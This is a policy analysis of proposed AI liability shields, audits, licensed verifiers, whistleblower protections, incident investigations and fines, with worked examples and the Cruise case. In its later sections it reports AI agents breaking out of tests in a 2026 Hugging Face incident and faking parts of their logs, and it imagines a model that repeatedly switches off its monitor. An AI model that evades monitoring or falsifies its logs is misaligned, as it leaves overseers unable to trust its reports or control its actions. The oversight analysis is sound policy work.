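Anyone injured by a company's product can still sue the company, even if it has a waiver from a government rule. A liability shield would limit such lawsuits for a developer that publishes documents about its model or obtains a certificate from an outside body. The people at risk would then bear losses that the developer would otherwise have paid for, so they would benefit only if the documents or the certificate made an injury less likely.

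### Who pays without a shield

The usual claim against a careless company is negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), sets out the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A developer is negligent if a reasonable company in its position would have tested the model more, warned its users or delayed the release.

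Product liability concerns defects in the product, and for some defects the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), a bill, lists the usual grounds: a defective design, inadequate instructions or warnings, and a failure to match an express warranty. Courts have not settled when software counts as a product. California's AB 316, a 2025 law, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee explained when it considered the bill.

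Suppose a radiologist uses an AI tool that misses a tumour because of a flaw the developer should have found. The patient's loss is $1 million.

| | Ordinary law | Developer has a shield |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist was careful | Developer pays $1 million | Patient bears $1 million |
| The radiologist was careless too, and the court puts 40% of the fault there | Developer pays $600,000, radiologist $400,000 | Radiologist pays $400,000 to $1 million, depending on the state's rules; patient bears the rest |

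The loss is the same in both columns. The shield moves the developer's share to the patient or the radiologist's insurer, neither of whom could have repaired the tool.

### The RISE Act clause by clause

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the best-known American proposal, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil claims over errors its product makes when a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client. The professional must hold a licence, owe duties to clients and exercise independent judgement. A radiologist would qualify, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a lump has no professional in between and could still sue the developer.

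To qualify for the liability shield, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before it deploys the product, and keep both current. The model card describes the training data, the tests, the results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including the hidden text it receives before a user types anything, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate its answers. SB 53 does not require any document as revealing as this specification. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failure modes.

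Under RISE, the developer may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must publish a reason for each redaction. SB 53 is looser and lets a company withhold a trade secret even if it is relevant to safety. But nobody would check the redactions under RISE until a patient sued and a court had to decide whether the developer qualified for protection.

The shield covers ordinary carelessness but not recklessness or wilful misconduct, and victims can still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The bill defines an error partly as a false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. Victims also have to prove foreseeable harm in a negligence case, so the shield would mostly block claims that they would otherwise win against careless developers.

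### A flaw found on day 0

The developer has 30 days to update its documents after it deploys a new version or discovers "a new and material failure mode". Under the text, a developer that misses this deadline loses its protection only if the missing update "proximately causes a harm occurring after that date". VentureBeat (2025) reported a stricter rule, in which missing the deadline is enough to lose the protection.

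Suppose the developer of the radiology tool learns on day 0 that the tool misses tumours in patients with a certain implant, and never updates the documents. The tool harms one patient on day 20 and another on day 45.

| Harm | Does the shield hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Yes, unless the developer was reckless | The deadline was day 30 |
| Day 45, and the radiologist would have read an update and ordered another scan | No | The missing update caused the harm |
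| Day 45, and the radiologist never reads the documents | Yes, unless the developer was reckless | An update would have changed nothing |

The patient harmed on day 20 does not regain the claim on day 31 or later, even if the developer stays silent. The patient harmed on day 45 may regain the right to sue, but must still prove negligence or a defect.

The first patient could argue that it is reckless to know of a dangerous flaw and say nothing. That argument might succeed if the developer had confirmed the flaw on day 0, but probably not if the developer spent three weeks checking whether the flaw was real. The patient could also point to the duty to document "known limitations", which has no grace period of its own. A court would probably reject that argument because it would make the 30-day grace period pointless.

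The law could require developers to send a short warning within 72 hours of discovering any flaw that might injure someone, and allow them 30 days to provide the full documents. The liability shield would not apply to injuries from that flaw until the developer sent the warning. A developer that claims a warning would have made no difference should also have to prove it, since an injured patient, for example, has little chance of proving that a radiologist would have read one.

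Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised Lummis's office and tentatively endorsed the bill, also worried that 30 days could be too long in a crisis. According to VentureBeat, he noted that a company could accept liability and keep its specification secret. If publication would cost each of two developers $5 million in lost secrets, one that expects to pay $2 million in damages would choose secrecy, while one that expects to pay $12 million would publish. The shield would therefore attract the developers whose products injure the most people. Professionals most need to read those developers' documents, but the people injured by their products would also give up the most in damages.

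PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as still in the Senate Commerce Committee, and it will lapse in January.

### Illinois and the hundredth victim

While the RISE Act deals with professional mistakes, Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have applied the same kind of exchange to catastrophes. It defined a critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

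A developer would not have been liable for such a harm if it had not caused it intentionally or recklessly and had published two documents: a safety protocol, which it also had to follow before release, and a transparency report. The bill therefore did tie protection for the gravest harms to published safety reports, but it asked for very little:

- The report had only to identify the model and summarise the test results and the steps taken to address risks.
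- The developer could make "appropriate" redactions for trade secrets and proprietary information without giving reasons.
- Nothing required an update when the developer discovered a new danger.
- A developer that complied with another state's "substantially similar" framework counted as complying, so obeying California's SB 53 might have been enough.

If the last reading is right, Illinois would have given up its residents' claims for documents that the largest developers already had to publish.

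The threshold also meant that a developer could owe less for a worse disaster. If courts awarded $8 million for each death, an otherwise qualifying disaster that killed 99 people would cost the developer $792 million, while one that killed 100 would cost it nothing. Supporters of a limit on catastrophic liability can fairly argue that a bankrupt company compensates nobody, but this shield began at a level of damage that the largest developers could pay for.

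State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, sponsored SB 3444. Cutinello, who covered the hearing for The Daily Line, reported that the bill was an initiative of OpenAI. OpenAI said that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reported that Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Two law professors told Munis that the bill required too little of developers. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law on highly dangerous activities does not usually require victims to prove intent or recklessness. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

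The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The question, as the group described it, did not mention what companies would do in return, so the figure probably overstates opposition to limiting liability in exchange for disclosure.

On 12 May, OpenAI withdrew its support for the bill in written testimony and endorsed mandatory outside audits, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026). The bill missed its deadlines, and its official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires audits and contains no such shield.

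### California's certificate

Under the original version of State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, a developer would instead have earned legal protection by obtaining a certificate from a private body approved by the Attorney General. Such bodies are now called independent verification organisations. McNerney's office presented the standards as voluntary, with legal protection as the reward for meeting them.

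The March 2025 version made a certificate that was valid at the time of the injury a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, even if the developer had been reckless, unless the misconduct was intentional. The Senate Judiciary Committee read the defence as also covering the developer's customers. In its example, a company puts certified driving software in its cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer.

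A certificate also stays valid until somebody withdraws it. If a developer discovered a flaw on 1 March and the certifier acted on 1 June, everyone injured in between would have no claim, whereas the RISE Act's deadline would have passed on 31 March. The committee also feared that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. It noted that the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

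Trade groups that might have welcomed a liability shield also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that it left "heightened care" and "significant harm" undefined. Companies cannot rely on a defence if they don't know how to qualify for it or what would make them lose it.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, for developers only. A court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless admissible evidence showed otherwise. This version stalled in committee in May 2025, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025).

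The law that Newsom signed in September 2026 contains neither the defence nor the presumption. Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, says the exact meaning is unclear but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A plaintiff could presumably also ask what the audit found and why the developer did not act on it.

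### Arguments for and against a shield

The sponsors mainly argue that a liability shield would provide legal certainty. According to *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, differing state liability rules discourage investment in tools for professionals. A federal shield would replace many of those rules with one. Dean Ball, who also favours regulating companies rather than models, called a federal liability standard the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to unite behind, according to *In The News*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. Under the RISE Act, parties could still litigate many questions, such as whether a failure was "material" and whether the developer was reckless.

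*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues more generally that lawsuits over many widely sold products may cost more than they are worth. Buyers and regulators already punish makers of dangerous goods, and many victims have insurance. Delivering a dollar to a victim also takes roughly a dollar in legal and administrative costs.

That argument supports limiting liability in exchange for disclosure when buyers can act on what they learn. A hospital, for example, can stop using a tool that misreads scans. But a person poisoned with a weapon that a chatbot helped to design was never the developer's customer and could not have used the developer's safety protocol to protect themselves. This is the best reason to treat the two bills differently. Under the RISE Act, disclosure at least goes to a professional who owes the patient a duty of care. Similarly, under US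 drug law, a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor has usually met its duty to warn the patient. The RISE Act goes further because it also covers defective designs, which a radiologist cannot repair even after reading about them.

Supporters also say that a shield gives developers a strong reason to disclose, which it can if the law does not already require the same documents. But a legislature can also require them outright. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which includes annual audits. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have required large developers to hire licensed verifiers twice a year. If the main developers will accept audits without a shield, the public has little reason to give up its right to sue in exchange for them.

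The effect on care is harder to measure. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned that companies using certified products would have a reason not to look for dangers, because then nobody could show they had caused harm intentionally. A recklessness exception creates a similar problem. Recklessness depends on what the developer knew, so each test it runs could produce evidence that makes it lose the shield. In a negligence case, by contrast, failing to test can itself be negligent.

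A shield can also let an industry set its own standard. The RISE Act requires a model card at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so a card with little detail would qualify if every developer published one like it. Under negligence law, courts have long been able to find an industry's usual practice inadequate. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, a US appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The Consumer Attorneys of California made a related point against SB 813, arguing that a company that follows a good standard can already use that fact in its defence, and that a court can reject a bad standard. The final wording of SB 813 still allows both.

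### Caps, presumptions and narrower shields

A legislature can limit developers' liability without removing it entirely. Suppose a developer could spend $3 million on a precaution that would prevent an accident with a 10% chance of happening and $50 million of harm if it did. The expected harm is $5 million, so the precaution is worth taking. Assume that a court would find the developer negligent for skipping it.

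| Rule | What the developer expects to pay if it skips the precaution | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $5 million | Yes |
| Full shield | Nothing | No |
| Damages capped at $20 million | $2 million | No |
| Damages capped at $40 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Presumption that defeats 10% of valid claims | $4.5 million | Yes |
| Presumption that defeats 50% of valid claims | $2.5 million | No |

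In this example, a cap below $30 million removes the developer's financial reason to act. A real legislature would not know that figure, and the right cap for one accident would be too low for another. Evidence from medicine also suggests caution about caps. Zabinski and Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), found that hospital safety gradually worsened, relative to other states, in five US states that capped certain malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. Doctors differ from AI developers in many ways, but the study is evidence against the claim that reputation alone keeps people careful.

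A cap on damages makes more sense when the law also guarantees that money will be available to pay victims. Since 1957, US law has limited total damages for a nuclear accident while requiring reactor operators to arrange financial cover. Operators now carry insurance and must share any costs above it, up to a combined total of roughly $16 billion. Victims of a disaster caused by a small AI laboratory might receive more under such a scheme than from an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company. SB 3444 effectively capped damages at zero and required no insurance.

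The presumption in SB 813 would probably have had little effect. A victim who sues for negligence must already prove carelessness, so a presumption that contrary evidence can overcome changes few cases. It would matter more if the law required especially strong evidence to overcome it, but then it would begin to work like a liability shield. Either way, a certificate issued before the developer discovered a flaw should not count as evidence of how the developer behaved afterwards.

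The law could also pay victims from a fund. In the United States, people injured by certain vaccines must apply to a federal programme before they can sue. The programme is financed by a tax on each dose, and applicants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A similar fund for AI would address the objection that limiting lawsuits leaves victims unpaid. However, the vaccine programme works partly because it has a list of recognised injuries for each vaccine, and nobody could yet write such a list for a general-purpose model. A fund for one use, such as reading medical scans, would be easier to run. Developers with worse injury records should pay a higher tax, because otherwise the fund would compensate victims without discouraging carelessness.

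If a legislature still wants to shield developers from lawsuits, it could limit the protection to flaws they disclosed. For example, a developer that had clearly told radiologists that its tool misses tumours near a certain implant would have a defence if a radiologist relied on the tool for a patient with that implant. It would have no defence for a flaw it concealed or never looked for, a defect that a warning could not cure, or an injury to someone outside the professional relationship. Each flaw the developer found and published would reduce its liability, so it would have a reason to keep testing after release.

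## Checking that disclosures are true

Disclosure duties and safe harbours both fail if nobody notices false reports. Suppose a developer tells the state that its models escaped from tests twice last quarter, when the true figure is 40. The state will send its few experts to companies that reported more escapes. If the law also protects developers that report, this one gets the protection without giving the state accurate information. A rival that honestly reported 40 escapes would face more questions, so it has a reason to report fewer next time.

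Omissions are harder to detect than lies. A developer can describe only the tests that went well, or give an accurate account of a break-in but leave out the embarrassing details. To spot the omission, someone has to compare the disclosure with the model or the company's records. Auditors, outside researchers, employees and public investigators can do this if the law gives them access and protects them.

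The law must also forbid misleading statements. The Illinois act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk in any document. The FRONTIER Act would forbid developers to knowingly convey "a false impression", wording that suits incomplete statements well. But that ban covers only transparency reports, according to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives. It would not cover a misleading incident report, although a general federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a federal agency. A drafter could combine the FRONTIER Act's wording with the broader scope of the Illinois ban.

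### Why two legislatures dropped audits

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required annual outside audits, as Mission Local notes. Similar duties were later removed from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which CSIS attributes to industry opposition and a lack of agreement about what to require.

The EU had the same argument and reached a compromise. Its Code of Practice requires outside evaluation, but a company may skip it if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Companies complained that even this went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped write the Code, replied that companies should not assess their own work.

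Opponents of mandatory audits are right that frontier AI has no equivalent of the detailed standards used in financial audits, which took decades to develop. Few firms have the skills to audit frontier AI developers, either. But these are better reasons to delay audits or use government examiners than to have no audits. Illinois chose to delay and will require audits from 2028.

### What the Illinois auditor will check

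Under the Illinois act, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

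The audit covers only the section of the act on safety frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in the next section, so an auditor would check whether the developer followed its own procedure for handling incidents, but would not have to check whether it reported them to the state. A cross-reference to the next section would extend the audit to cover that duty.

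The state also sees less than the auditor does. Illinois officials may ask for the audit report, but the developer may redact it first. Officials have no right to demand an unredacted copy, though the legislature seems to have expected them to obtain some, since the act's public-records exemption mentions unredacted reports "in the possession of" the state. A company could hide a bad finding by calling it a trade secret, and officials would have only the company's description of what was missing.

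### Who pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer can still hire a more lenient auditor next year. If an auditor makes $500,000 in profit from each year's audit and hopes to keep the client for eight more years, a harsh report puts $4 million in future profit at risk.

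The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' readings with independent measurements. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%.

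For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Measuring chimney smoke again is also easier than repeating a judgement about a company's safety practices. Even so, the result is a strong argument against letting developers pick and pay their own auditors.

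*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), includes several of the same remedies. Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator. The regulator would also limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer, require verifiers to rotate, and restrict staff moves between verifiers and developers.

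The revenue limit would be hard to set in such a small market. If the law covers five developers, and a verifier splits its work equally among them and has no other clients, it earns 20% of its revenue from each. A limit below 20% would exclude every specialist firm. ARI would adjust the limit to the size of the market, but rotation and random assignment seem more useful while there are so few clients.

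### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to have an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. A very large developer would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The verifier is supposed to object to a weak framework, which an auditor could pass as long as the company followed it.

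The verifier would report to the company and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not soften a finding before the government read it. The company would have 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the verifier would have another seven to judge the response. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend work on the model.

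The bill sets a weak standard for passing. A developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $200 billion and a 2% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes, even if the developer refused to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that would have halved the risk. A better test would also require every safeguard whose benefit clearly exceeds its cost.

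The verifiers would not start work soon. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late August to write the licensing rules. If the first suitable verifier received its licence on 1 January 2028, the largest developers would have until 1 January 2029 to hire one.

Fathom, which has promoted this model in several legislatures, welcomes the bill because competing verifiers could improve their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite rules. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also stresses the expertise and capacity of private specialists. The bill only partly supports Fathom's description of the verifiers as "accountable for real-world outcomes". The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended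 a remedy that the developer ignored. This rule gives verifiers a good reason to report problems.

However, the bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A company that lost its factory could not sue a verifier that had lied about the model. The bill forbids verifiers from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its fines for false statements apply only to developers. ARI would allow limited protection while government examiners check the same risks, but would withdraw it once the public depends on the private verifiers.

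### Minimum standards for the framework

ARI would have the government set a minimum standard for each developer's framework. A framework would have to cover five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models that escape control or pursue aims of their own. For each risk, the developer would have to explain its tests and why they are sufficient, state the behaviour or test result that triggers a response, and say when it will notify the government. It would also have to name an officer responsible for the framework and state the conditions under which it would stop development.

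These requirements would make it easier to prove a statement false, because an examiner could check whether a model scored above a stated threshold and whether the company then did what it had said it would.

The regulator would update the standards regularly and could never reduce the public's margin of safety, though it could relax a technical requirement if better science made that safe. The FRONTIER Act also calls for minimum requirements but contains no rule against weakening them later.

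ARI proposes that when there is a dispute about whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should halt development or release until someone resolves it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog's complaint could then have kept the model off the market. The proposal needs more work, because the statute would have to specify who can raise such a dispute and how quickly the regulator must decide it.

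ARI would also have government examiners do all the checking at first, because it sees no healthy market of private verifiers today. Private firms would join later, one risk at a time, once the regulator certified that enough qualified firms existed. The government alone would always judge whether a framework is adequate. Starting with government examiners avoids the FRONTIER Act's wait for a first licence, but the government would have to compete for staff with developers, who can pay far more.

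### Outside testers

A researcher with an ordinary account can check a developer's claims about a released model without the developer's help. But testing a safeguard usually means trying to get round it, which most companies' terms of use forbid. The company can close the account, and the researcher may also fear a lawsuit under laws against computer intrusion or against breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. Midjourney, for example, banned the artist Reid Southen after Southen's tests of its image generator produced near-copies of film stills.

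*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow published rules for disclosing flaws, and not to close their accounts for it. Because a company cannot easily distinguish a researcher's prompts from an attacker's, a trusted outside body such as a university could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a fair appeal. The promise about accounts matters because a researcher who cannot use the model has nothing to publish, even if fully protected from lawsuits.

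Companies have adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI widened its promise not to sue to include academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise for AI research that other companies can adopt. These promises are voluntary, and a company can generally withdraw them for future research.

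Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice agree to give independent evaluators free access to their models for research on the most serious risks. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing the results. Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public, use their findings as a threat or ignore the company's disclosure policy.

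American law gives independent researchers less protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer-crime statute, but companies can still sue them. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks, after the Copyright Office advised that the researchers' difficulties came largely from companies' control over access rather than from the ban. Neither the Illinois act nor the FRONTIER Act protects independent testers, and SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators.

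A statute could turn the Code's conditions into a legal right and add a deadline for appeals. A company could still suspend a suspicious account, but it would have to justify the suspension within, say, ten days. This would improve the checks on transparency reports, but it would not have exposed the breakouts of 2026, because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that no outsider could use.

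### Employees who report a danger

Employees can see unreleased models, internal messages and abandoned tests, but they may lose their jobs if they speak up. Contracts can also silence them after they leave. In May 2024, after press reports, OpenAI stopped enforcing agreements under which former employees could lose their vested shares for criticising the company.

Under the text of SB 53 in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a frontier developer may not prevent some workers, called "covered employees", from reporting certain dangers to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, including by contract. It also may not retaliate against them for such a report. The list of recipients omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, while Illinois includes its emergency agency.

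LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act protects all employees who report a violation of it. Only covered employees, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation of law. It is unclear exactly who belongs to that group.

Suppose a model repeatedly switches off its monitor in a way that creates a catastrophic risk, but the company has broken no rule. A safety tester on the staff would be protected if they reported this to the Attorney General. A programmer in the billing department who noticed the same logs probably would not be. Contractors do much of the testing, but a contractor hired to attack the model would not be protected either because, according to the California Legislature, legislators removed contractors from the bill. If the company had also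 concealed a reportable incident, the programmer would be protected but the contractor still would not.

Large developers in California must also run a channel for anonymous internal reports. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors, excluding any officer or director the report accuses. The summaries make it harder for directors to claim later that nobody told them. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that a court order protecting the employee stays in force while the company appeals.

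CSIS criticises New York for dropping whistleblower rules from the RAISE Act. The state's general labour law partly fills this gap, since it already protects employees, and many individual contractors, who report a substantial danger to public health or safety.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no whistleblower section, although the sponsors' June draft had one. Employees, like any member of the public, could send confidential incident reports to the Under Secretary, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing them for it. The bill could also weaken California's whistleblower protection, because it would displace state rules on what developers disclose. If SB 53's reporting duties disappeared, employees would have fewer violations to report. The sponsors could restore the whistleblower section and extend it to contractors and to every employee with reasonable grounds for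 concern.

### Investigators who can demand documents

After a serious failure, the company may not want to hand over the evidence needed to establish what happened. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary receive and review incident reports but not issue subpoenas (legal orders to produce documents or testimony) to check them. For a very large developer, the Under Secretary could order a special assessment after an incident and then demand the verifier's supporting materials. For any smaller frontier developer, the Under Secretary would have to accept the report or persuade the Attorney General to sue.

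The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what a company may permit when it has a choice. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. They examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, concentrating on the last week, according to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

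The investigators found valuable evidence, including that agents had faked parts of their logs. Redwood Research says OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. But the investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or how well the company investigated and repaired the damage. Mission Local reports that the investigators had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine its safeguards or whether it responded properly to what it knew. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, more than a month before the period the investigators studied.

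OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* accurately calls this work an assessment of "model behavior", but the public could easily mistake it for an investigation of the company. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR believes a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Investigators would have to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and find out whether particular training runs had taught the models to misbehave.

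Aviation has a public body for such work, the National Transportation Safety Board. It can issue subpoenas, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so a company's lawyers have less reason to obstruct the board. The US government created a weaker version for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, under an executive order in 2022. That board published a critical report on an intrusion at Microsoft but could not compel evidence, and in January 2025 the government dismissed its members while they were investigating another major breach. A statute can give an investigating body the power to compel evidence and make it harder to disband.

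The European Commission can already demand documents from a developer, test its model and fine the company for incomplete or misleading answers. An American statute could give the same powers to the technical office that receives incident reports, but only for reported or suspected incidents. A court would settle disputes over what the company must hand over.

### Whether the fines are large enough

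SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". Legislators lowered the cap from $10 million late in the process. Illinois caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

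Kaplow and Shavell showed that a company will report a failure only if reporting costs no more than the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty for hiding it. The table applies this to an incident that would cost $15 million to report, counting one euro as one dollar. The FRONTIER Act would count each day of a continuing violation separately, so its row assumes that the company hides the incident for 180 days.

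| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $40 billion in revenue | Chance of discovery at which the $40 billion company would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.0025% | Even certainty is not enough |
| Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.0075% | Even certainty is not enough |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $180 million | 36% | 0.45% | 8.3% |
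| EU | 3% of revenue or €15 million | 3% | 3% | 1.25% |

These figures in some ways understate what a developer risks by concealing a problem, since one cover-up may involve several violations and a state can also sue under general law. But courts and regulators rarely impose the maximum. Even so, the state fines alone give a large developer little reason to report anything expensive.

Better detection allows a smaller fine. If reporting a failure costs a company $15 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, the fine must be $150 million to make reporting worthwhile. If audits and whistleblowers raise the chance to 50%, $30 million is enough. A smaller fine is useful because a very large one can also discourage a company from looking for failures. The heaviest penalty should therefore fall on hiding a failure or lying about it. ARI would add that no developer should face a penalty for a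 truthful disclosure alone, and would protect companies that correct their own errors in good faith.

### Cruise

The case of Cruise, a self-driving car company owned mainly by General Motors, shows how an incomplete report can harm a company more than a fine. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

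Cruise staff showed regulators a video of the crash the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later concluded that a bad internet connection had probably interrupted the video, and that the staff had chosen to rely on it instead of describing what happened. Cruise's written reports to the federal road-safety regulator also left out the dragging.

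| Date | Authority | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.5 million and extra reporting duties |
| November 2024 | US Justice Department | $500,000 for a false report, in an agreement that deferred prosecution |

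The fines came to about $2.1 million, roughly 0.02% of the more than $10 billion that General Motors spent on Cruise. The suspension did far more damage. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other senior staff and laid off about a quarter of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. High costs and strong competition contributed to that decision, and the crash itself would have hurt Cruise even if the company had reported everything. But the Department of Motor Vehicles cited the misrepresentation as one of its reasons for the suspension.

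The department could act within weeks because Cruise needed its permission to operate. California does not require frontier developers to get such permission. The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders only when a catastrophic risk is imminent, so the Secretary could not issue one merely because a company had lied about a past incident.

From January 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current registration, but the penalty for false information in the registration is only $1,000 a day. The legislature could let the state suspend the registration of a developer that knowingly files a false incident report. The suspension would at first cover only the model or type of test that the report concerned. A court should be able to review the suspension quickly, and the suspension should end once the developer has corrected the report and an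 outside examiner has confirmed the correction.

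## Putting both tools in one law

California could punish Cruise quickly because the company needed a permit to run its driverless cars. An exemption can give a frontier AI regulator similar leverage, since a developer that wants to keep its freedom to experiment has a reason to report what goes wrong. US law already combines exemptions with reporting for new drugs, nuclear plants and self-driving cars.

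### Drugs, reactors and driverless cars

| | What the company may do | What it must report | What ends the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
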